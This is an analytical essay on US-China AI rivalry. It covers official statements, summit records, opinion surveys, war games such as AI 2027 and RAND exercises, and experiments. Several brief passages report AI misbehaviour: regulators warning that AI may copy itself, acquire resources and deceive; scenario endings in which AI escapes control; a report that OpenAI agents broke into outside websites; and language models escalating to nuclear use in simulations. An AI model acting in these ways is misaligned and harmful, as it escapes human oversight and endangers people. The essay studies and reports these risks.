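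Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, was blunter in a state media article on 13 September. He called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint. He warned that AI could endanger Party rule, infrastructure, data and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited it. Intelligence chiefs tend to emphasise foreign threats, but the article still shows that at least one senior Chinese official also describes AI as a contest. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing expects the winner to take everything, which it would have to believe before it considered an attack.

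China's internet regulator has gone further in warning about loss of control. The 2025 edition of its AI safety framework warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2026 edition, which came out the day after Chen's article, adds that AI is increasingly capable of deception. These warnings matter more than remarks at a conference because Chinese companies have to pay attention to this regulator.

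On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) collected the reactions. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others thought the journal was giving its own view rather than announcing a policy, and the article doesn't call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take *zhineng baofa*, the term translated as "intelligence explosion", more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could just mean rapid progress.

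The passage about human survival is alarming under either reading, so the translation matters less than it seems to. A more serious doubt is whether the passage's appearance in *Qiushi* reflects a change in policy. Officials can now see that they can discuss the idea without looking foolish, but they have not been told to act on it. Similar language in a government work report or in rules that bind Chinese developers would be better evidence of a change.

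Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, sees no reason to slow down. "Development is the main thing," he told a forum in Hong Kong, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian news site Sia.ru. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals, but that is a large exception because it covers the systems that frighten safety researchers most. An interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* leans toward caution, which its subtitle sums up as better slow than sorry, though the newspaper notes that the views are not necessarily its own. So Chinese state media allow real argument about pace, at least on superintelligence as opposed to the Party's economic plans.

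They allow less doubt about China's ability to cope. In late November a New York Times opinion article predicted that China would panic over AI and clamp down on its own companies, and advised Americans who feared losing the lead to be patient. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* compared the article to fiction and said Americans were the ones panicking.

Global Times had reacted far more angrily to the CNAS report on how America might respond to a Chinese lead. Its commentary called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said American containment had slipped into "fantasies of force". It noted that both countries have nuclear weapons, but made no specific threat and ended by asking for open cooperation. The paper is often more nationalistic than the Chinese government, and it published this piece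 in English for foreign readers. Still, the commentary shows how a contingency study can look to a rival. It treated an exercise the report recommended as a call for air strikes, as several Western headlines had done.

### Do Chinese developers expect superintelligence?

According to jacquesthibs, Chinese AI companies seem to be becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to do most human work but give little thought to artificial superintelligence (ASI), or systems far beyond human ability. He thinks this could change quickly.

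Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal much the same thing. They trail the Americans by months or more, and an existential threat seems remote to them. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, suggested as a reason that people in American laboratories work with more advanced systems and so may see more dangerous behaviour.

Yet some of these companies are working on AI that can improve itself, which is supposed to lead to superintelligence. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told employees in July that the company would spend two years on this work. He also promised billions of dollars for safety, including research into how AI makes decisions. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea".

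An American official who reads Tang's plan could easily conclude that China is racing for superintelligence, while Tang's engineers may see the plan as the next sensible way to save labour. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted rivals to deter an "intelligence recursion" by threatening sabotage. A company that sees self-improvement as ordinary engineering may not realise that it is approaching a rival's red line.

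American capabilities have also provoked China without any speeches about winning. When Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint. In August Z.ai said that it had. This is the best example from 2026 of China racing in response to an American advance, and it resembles the reactions to Hiroshima and AlphaGo. It also suggests that toning down American political rhetoric would not be enough to prevent a response, because anyone who tested the models could still see what they can do.

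### Who told Washington it was in a race?

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when officials and defence contractors read China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this history, drawing on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim (2026). The Chinese plan had borrowed from the Obama administration's papers, so the Americans were partly afraid of an idea that came from their own government.

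Companies soon began citing competition with China to argue against restrictions on technology and for more military spending on AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. The data firm Scale AI and the defence contractor Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

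In 2021, a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer describes the commission as full of industry insiders. People from the commission and like-minded think tanks then joined the Biden administration and worked on the chip controls. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "must win the AI war". Six weeks later, Wang and Schmidt co-wrote the paper warning that a bid for AI dominance would invite sabotage.

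This is good evidence that companies spread the idea of a race and profited from it, but weaker evidence that they persuaded officials who would otherwise have been relaxed about China. The chip controls are hard to explain by corporate influence, because they contributed to Nvidia losing nearly all of its Chinese market. But companies have different interests, and a developer such as Anthropic sells no chips, while the controls weaken its Chinese competitors.

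Many of the people who promoted the race were probably sincere. Transformer acknowledges that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that many people underestimate China. He thinks it would have a clear path to being competitive once the Party recognised the importance of AGI, at least while security at American laboratories stays poor. He has since founded a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. His financial interest does not show that his belief is insincere or false. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at two of the think tanks in its story.

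The fear has to be judged by what China does. China wants independence from American technology and spies on American companies, and its security minister describes AI as a battleground. It has not visibly started a crash programme for AGI. Americans have plenty of grounds to worry about Chinese power in general, but very little evidence that Beijing is months from a superintelligence programme of its own.

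### September 2026

On 8 September Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, relayed the warnings to Chinese readers as news. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the Global Times report.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to slow down, and proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination between companies and eventually global cooperation. But he wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger", and that America should keep its chip controls and other measures to slow China. He argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, so their lead should be as large as possible.

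Chen's article appeared the next day. On 14 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook for holding back a rival. Trump posted the same day that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. On 22 September he told the United Nations that America rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", The Korea Times reported in *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

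Four days later, after talks with Xi in Washington, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress" because America was ahead. He also said, according to CBS News, that a country in the lead doesn't open up its work.

Within two weeks, Beijing had called American talk of slowing down a trick to hold China back, and Trump had called Chinese talk of safety a trick to hold America back. Offers of restraint fail this way in a trust dilemma because each side already doubts the other and takes the offer as a reason for more doubt.

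Amodei's condition made the trick easy to suspect. If America is seven months ahead, it can slow down by up to seven months in total before China draws level. If China speeds up and narrows the gap to four months, America can slow down by only four. If China holds back and the gap grows to ten, America could slow down more but has not promised to. China therefore gets no guaranteed reward for its own restraint, and the chip controls it most resents stay in place.

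If Beijing also adopted Amodei's rule of slowing down only when ahead, the two countries would never slow down together, and neither would slow down if they were level. Both could follow a rule of holding back as long as the other does, but that would require verification. Amodei's version is attractive because America can act on it alone, without trusting anyone.

It is best understood as a plan for American caution that offers China little, and it has some merit on those terms. In Roussel's model, a comfortable American lead allowed the United States to pause while China raced. This was much safer than a race between equals but more dangerous than a pause by both countries.

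Zilan Qian's objection is that the lead may never be comfortable enough. In Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. She thinks that Americans keep adding other Chinese strengths to the comparison, even though these would make little difference at the frontier during a slowdown:

- China has many talented researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born ones who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
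- It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks.
- It has a great deal of surveillance data, but developers need specialised data to refine their models, and Chinese laboratories still buy some of that.

Qian argues persuasively that if every Chinese success raises the lead America thinks it needs, America will never consider its lead large enough to slow down. However, the current lead would barely cover the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

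Beijing's objection is still strange, because a slowdown would have helped it to catch up. The spokesman may have been replying to the part about keeping China behind, or defending China's pace against pressure to slow down as well. He wasn't ruling out talks about safety. On 28 September another ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue its AI dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

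### Two summits and two sets of records

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. The two governments have given partly different accounts of what they agreed on AI.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents involving AI (September) | A channel for reporting them, and a dialogue with its next exchange by November | The same |
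| Name of the technology (September) | Both will use "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording |
| Safety (November) | "Joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination, with AI always under human control |
| Military use (November) | Humans involved in any military decision that AI makes | No mention in the official record |

The first two American entries come from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and said the two sides would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

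Beijing said it attached importance to the American position on the name "super intelligence" and respected the wording Washington had adopted, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The reply was polite but did not express agreement. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that one Chinese scholar, Jiang Yuhao, saw the name as a rebrand that does nothing to solve AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry. If many officials share his view, American boasts about "super intelligence" will frighten Beijing less than a literal reading would suggest.

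The incident channel may be the most useful result. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside websites that year, including an Australian government portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry's website, officials there might well mistake it for a deliberate American attack. Because neither country wants a war over a mistake, a phone call might prevent a crisis even if the two were in deadlock.

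The military pledge is much vaguer. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would break the first standard but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the record on the Chinese government's website, reports that Xi asked for human control of AI in general but doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that by late November neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

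Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, in which America had to stay ahead. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but also that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent: Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Between the two summits, his defence secretary announced a new command for autonomous warfare. A Chinese planner will probably give the new command more weight than the agreement, because a command has a budget.

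The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders held hands and briefly hugged. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". That assurance illustrates the commitment problem, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and he cannot bind his successor.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. On 10 November Bessent said it would cover how each country tests models before release, how to keep humans in control, and a direct line for serious incidents, according to *Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report (Minh Phương, 2026). Xinhua's record of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention a session of the dialogue. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the promised "exchange" might just mean the leaders' own meeting. If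 so, the two governments kept their promise without doing any of the technical work Bessent described.

Both countries are also recruiting partners. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed little circles, according to China News Service (2026). In July China launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization, meant for the countries that such circles leave out. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called it a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. She noted that earlier Chinese efforts like it had mostly disappointed, and wanted to see a broader range of members before she believed in this one.

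Beijing says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and Trump rejects global regulation of any kind. The bilateral talks are therefore the only forum both sides accept for discussing restraint. So far they have produced a telephone line and a pledge that only one side has described.

### What experts and the public want

Surveys can check official claims about what a nation wants, though the American evidence is much better than the Chinese. For the largest expert survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. About 35 per cent said that slower global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27 per cent chose the current rate and 38 per cent a faster one. Because the question was about global progress, the answers don't show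 what researchers would want if only one country slowed down.

An earlier survey by Grace's group is weak evidence that Chinese scientists were not late to the idea of AGI. In 2016, researchers with undergraduate degrees from China typically expected machines to outperform humans at every task within 28 years, compared with 76 years for those with undergraduate degrees from the US. The sample was small, and the data are now ten years old.

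The American public favours caution much more than American researchers do. In July 2023 YouGov polled about 1,000 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. Seventy-two per cent preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group close to Schmidt that wants America to outcompete China, so the result can't be attributed to a sponsor that wanted it.

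Neither question mentioned China. Another AI Policy Institute poll, in June 2024, did mention foreign rivals, and 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans still preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. Respondents might have answered very differently if asked about letting China catch up.

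The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence banned, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent said that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. In early 2024 the University of Maryland questioned about 3,600 voters after showing them arguments for and against each proposal. Roughly four in five supported a treaty banning weapons that kill without human control, and nearly as many supported an international agency to regulate large AI projects. So Trump's refusal to slow AI development or accept global rules does not reflect a public demand for speed, although most voters probably care far more about prices than about the pace of AI or global rules for it.

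In a 2024 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Respondents who like AI products also don't necessarily want China to race America to superintelligence.

The closest evidence from China on slowing AI development comes from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. In April 2023, the center asked 566 people online about an American open letter that proposed a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Just over a quarter supported the pause, while about nine in ten wanted a safety and ethics framework for large models used in public services. The sample was small and not representative, and people in China may hesitate to contradict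 their government in a survey. They may also see less of the American argument. For example, when the American scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, an article on two of China's large news sites printed its timeline with every reference to China removed.

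## War games, scenarios and experiments

War games are more relevant than surveys of people's preferences to a claim about how rivals react, because players have to make choices while others are choosing too. However, the person playing the rival is hardly ever from the rival's own government.

### Intelligence Rising

The longest-running game about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, developed by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and others. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and leading technology companies. Each team decides what to research and what other actions to take, openly or in secret, and facilitators work out the consequences. The developers drew lessons from 43 games held over four years.

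The companies generally raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. According to Axios, governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. The developers said this concern had grown over time. Teams often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

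"Sometimes" does not specify how often, and the lessons come from the facilitators' experience of running the games. The game also assumes that AI will eventually transform the balance of power, so players cannot conclude, as a real government might, that AI is just another industrial technology. The game therefore mostly skips the step where a rival becomes convinced that the stakes are enormous, and is better evidence of what happens afterward.

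### Americans react to a Chinese push

RAND has run far more exercises, called "Day After AGI". RAND's Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run. RAND now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

The first published results, which are also the most useful here, come from six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). The players advise the American president, and a facilitator acts as the national security adviser. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

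Here China pushes and America reacts, which reverses the claim that a US push provokes rivals. The players often recommended investment and looser energy regulations, and some wanted to give American laboratories sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a faster, more aggressive response that bypassed normal government procedures. Players who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the lead over China in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

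The same news therefore led people to recommend either racing or bargaining, depending on what they already believed about AGI. If Chinese officials are similar, an American announcement would most strongly provoke those who already expect AGI to give a decisive advantage. Officials in Beijing might also split over whether to race or bargain, with each camp citing the announcement as proof of its view.

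Predd and colleagues do not say how many players took each side. Six runs are too few to settle the matter anyway, because a reaction that occurs in only 61 per cent of runs would still appear in all six about one time in 20. The scenario also stops before China can answer the American response, so it covers only half of one round of action and reaction.

The scenario assumes an extraordinary Chinese effort, too. The fictional programme costs more than Chinese government funds invested in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, by Beraja and his co-authors' estimate. Players could doubt that the programme would meet its deadline, but they had to accept that it existed. In Girven's summary of the scenario, China announces the programme instead of American spies discovering it. That difference matters in Debs and Monteiro's theory, because a rival that has to guess what it faces is more likely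 to attack.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research.

In the scenario "AI 2027", the Chinese leader commits to developing AGI in mid-2026, brings the country's AI researchers together under a company called DeepCent, and concentrates new chips at a single heavily guarded site. In early 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in response, but the guarded site withstands them. By the summer, American officials are discussing strikes on Chinese data centres, while Chinese leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan. In one ending the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to make their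 systems safe.

This story describes the full counter-response. Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence is not necessarily likely, because each added detail lowers the chance that events will happen exactly as written. The same detail makes the story more persuasive than a list of probabilities.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its writers repeatedly drafted the story up to an ending, threw the draft away and started again. They say they were not aiming for any particular ending. Redrafting is a reasonable way to find contradictions in a story, but it does not make the exercises independent tests of that story.

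Later exercises are even less independent. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a player's account, describes an exercise that explored what would happen if AI developed as fast as in *AI 2027*. About a dozen people played roles including the president, his chief of staff, the AI safety community and a rogue AI. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a newer AI Futures Project scenario from the same circle, repeats the Chinese theft. In it, DeepCent is more than six months behind, China has spies in every leading American company, and the theft succeeds without being subtle. The repetition shows that the writers still expect theft, but it adds little to the evidence that theft will happen.

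*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of scenario co-author Scott Alexander, explains the drastic reactions by the logic of preventive attack. The state about to come second has a strong incentive to "flip the gameboard". If the US were three months ahead, it might therefore face strikes on its data centres. But the same period could also give both sides a reason to make a deal. The post leaves readers to judge how likely that is.

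Some of the scenario's dates have already passed. As of December 2026, China has not visibly nationalised its AI research, and it is holding up hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in Hong Kong. A secret programme could have escaped notice, and the authors never claimed their dates were certain. Still, the real Chinese government has reacted more slowly to American progress than the fictional one did.

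Two AI Futures exercises differed in which government was cautious. The other players behaved roughly as they expected the real actors would. In "Plan A", a competent American administration feared extinction and led an international agreement to pause AI, and humans won easily because they managed to pause. In "Optimal China", the competent and frightened government was China's, which considered American dominance as unacceptable as extinction. China had much less leverage than America had in "Plan A", and the AIs won easily.

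Each was run only once, with players who mostly accept that AI could take over. Still, the results raise the possibility that a rival would badly want to stop an American push but could do little about it. That would be awkward for both sides of the debate, because the push would not provoke a damaging response, but nobody could stop the Americans from making a fatal mistake either.

### Officials at the table

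Serving officials have played several AI exercises in 2026, mostly about cyberattacks. In one, the US Army, Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies played through a crisis set in the Indo-Pacific in 2027, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The enemy used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people could respond. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, wondered afterwards whether a military might accept less human involvement in wartime than in peacetime. A government under pressure may therefore be less cautious in how it uses AI as well as in how it develops it.

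*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as cabinet ministers during a crisis in which criminals misused a government-backed AI model. The scenario was a domestic emergency and did not involve a race with a rival state.

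An exercise on 21 July 2026 came closer to the US-China rivalry. Members of two US House committees worked through a Taiwan crisis set in 2027, with an AI agent playing Beijing. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the exercise. The agent's moves reflect the texts about China it was trained on and the instructions its designers gave it, and nobody knows how closely either matches the thinking of China's leaders.

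The write-up also contains an example of the misreading that such exercises are supposed to study. CSIS interprets Xi's speech in Shanghai that month as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in AI, although the reported remarks were about human control and the overuse of national security arguments. Xi may well want that, but he didn't announce it there. If American analysts see a bid for dominance in a speech like that, Chinese analysts will almost certainly see one in the statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

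No organisation appears to have published a race-to-AGI exercise in which serving Chinese officials played China. This is the most serious gap in the evidence from games. An American who plays China can represent its capabilities quite well, because many of them are public, but has to guess what China's leaders fear and what they would risk.

### Experiments with a shared danger

Laboratory experiments let researchers randomly vary one condition and pay people according to how well they do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closest to directly testing an AI race. Its players took less care when they were losing. Most of the other relevant experiments were designed to study climate change or war.

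*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, published by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in 2008, reports one of the best known of these experiments. Students in groups of six each received €40 and could put money into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they all faced the same chance of losing all their remaining money. The researchers tested three probabilities of loss, with ten groups for each.

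| Chance of losing everything | Each player keeps if all pay half | Average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

People cooperated much more when the danger was high, which fits Roussel's model, in which states pause only if they think losing control would be bad enough. But half the groups failed even when cooperation was clearly in everyone's interest. A government convinced of the danger may still not hold back if it doubts that the others will.

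In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied what the players knew. When players knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid disaster, they nearly always contributed enough, even if they were unsure how bad the disaster would be. When they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. AI resembles the second case, because nobody can say which capability would make a system uncontrollable. An uncertain threshold can turn the race from a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence about where the danger begins might therefore encourage restraint more than further warnings about how bad the disaster would be.

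Dustin Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) deals with a part of the problem that the two climate games leave out, since their players can't attack each other or win by getting ahead. Pairs of subjects bargained over money while their relative strength changed. They fought more when they were more likely to play again, because a player about to become weaker had more to lose from the shift. Expecting to meet again, which makes people nicer in most games, made the commitment problem worse here, as Powell's theory predicts. A belief that AI will settle the balance of power for a very long time could have the same effect on governments.

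The participants were students playing for a few euros, whose decisions may differ from a Politburo's. The experiments are therefore more useful for showing how people's choices shift when one condition changes than for estimating the chance of a war.

### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz randomly gave Americans different information before asking them the same question about developing autonomous weapons. They were significantly more willing to develop such weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups might do so. This is a simple case of people reacting to a foreign push, but the respondents were members of the general public and the weapons were much less powerful than AGI.

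In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how different arguments about a US-China AI race affected American adults' views. Respondents read one of several short texts, such as a nationalist argument or a warning about the risks of an arms race, then rated two policies: investing more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, and cooperating with China even if America lost some of its advantage. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports that people who had read about the risks of an arms race favoured cooperation over investment. But respondents' ratings of the two policies were almost unrelated, and many supported both, apparently seeing no conflict between racing China and working with it.

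A public like that gives a president a lot of freedom to build up military AI and call for talks at the same time. Voters may find this consistent even if Beijing does not.

No published survey experiment seems to have measured Chinese support for attacking an AI project. The closest experiment on preventive attack with Chinese respondents concerns military force in general. Mark Bell and Kai Quek found in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2018) that people in China, like people in Western democracies, were less willing to use force against a democracy than against an autocracy. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of a Chinese strike on the United States, but only if the Chinese public would see the United States as a democracy during a crisis and China's leaders would care about public opinion.

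### When language models play

Researchers also run simulations in which language models make the decisions. These show how a model might behave if a government used it as an adviser or gave it authority to act, but not how governments themselves behave. The results also go out of date quickly.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each run simulations with eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict. The simulated countries built up arms against each other and, on rare occasions, used nuclear weapons. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are dated.

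*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models of the same period with national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. Humans and models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them considerably. The humans were more aggressive in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a Taiwan game held in December 2024. The human team kept raising the stakes and signalling that it would confront China, while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the conflict. The humans also changed their priorities during the game, and the AI largely kept to its original ones.

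In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. Human experts have been far more reluctant. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) found that senior players in American Cold War games usually avoided nuclear weapons, even though no real lives were at stake. The models Payne tested have already been replaced, and their successors may play differently.

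### What recurs, and the missing comparison

Some patterns recur across very different games and experiments. Players who fall behind take more risks, both in Intelligence Rising and in laboratory experiments. How strongly people react depends on how decisive they think AI will be, as with RAND's policy players, or how dangerous they think the shared threat is, as with Milinski's students. News of a foreign programme also makes Americans more willing to build their own.

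Attacks recur much less consistently. Some teams in Intelligence Rising used force, and the characters in *AI 2027* discuss it, but the players in Two Moonshots mainly argued about how fast to build and whether to negotiate. Language models escalate too inconsistently to support a conclusion either way. Theft appears often, though the same group of writers repeatedly included it in the AI Futures scenarios.

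None of these games tests whether the push itself provokes rivals, because none compares America pushing openly with America building the same technology quietly. A researcher could test this by giving teams playing China identical intelligence about American laboratories and having a randomly chosen half also hear the president promise to win. If the speech raised the share of teams that chose to race from 50 to 70 per cent, a study with about 93 teams in each half would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. RAND has already run hundreds of games, so that number is feasible, though recruiting Chinese officials to play would be harder.
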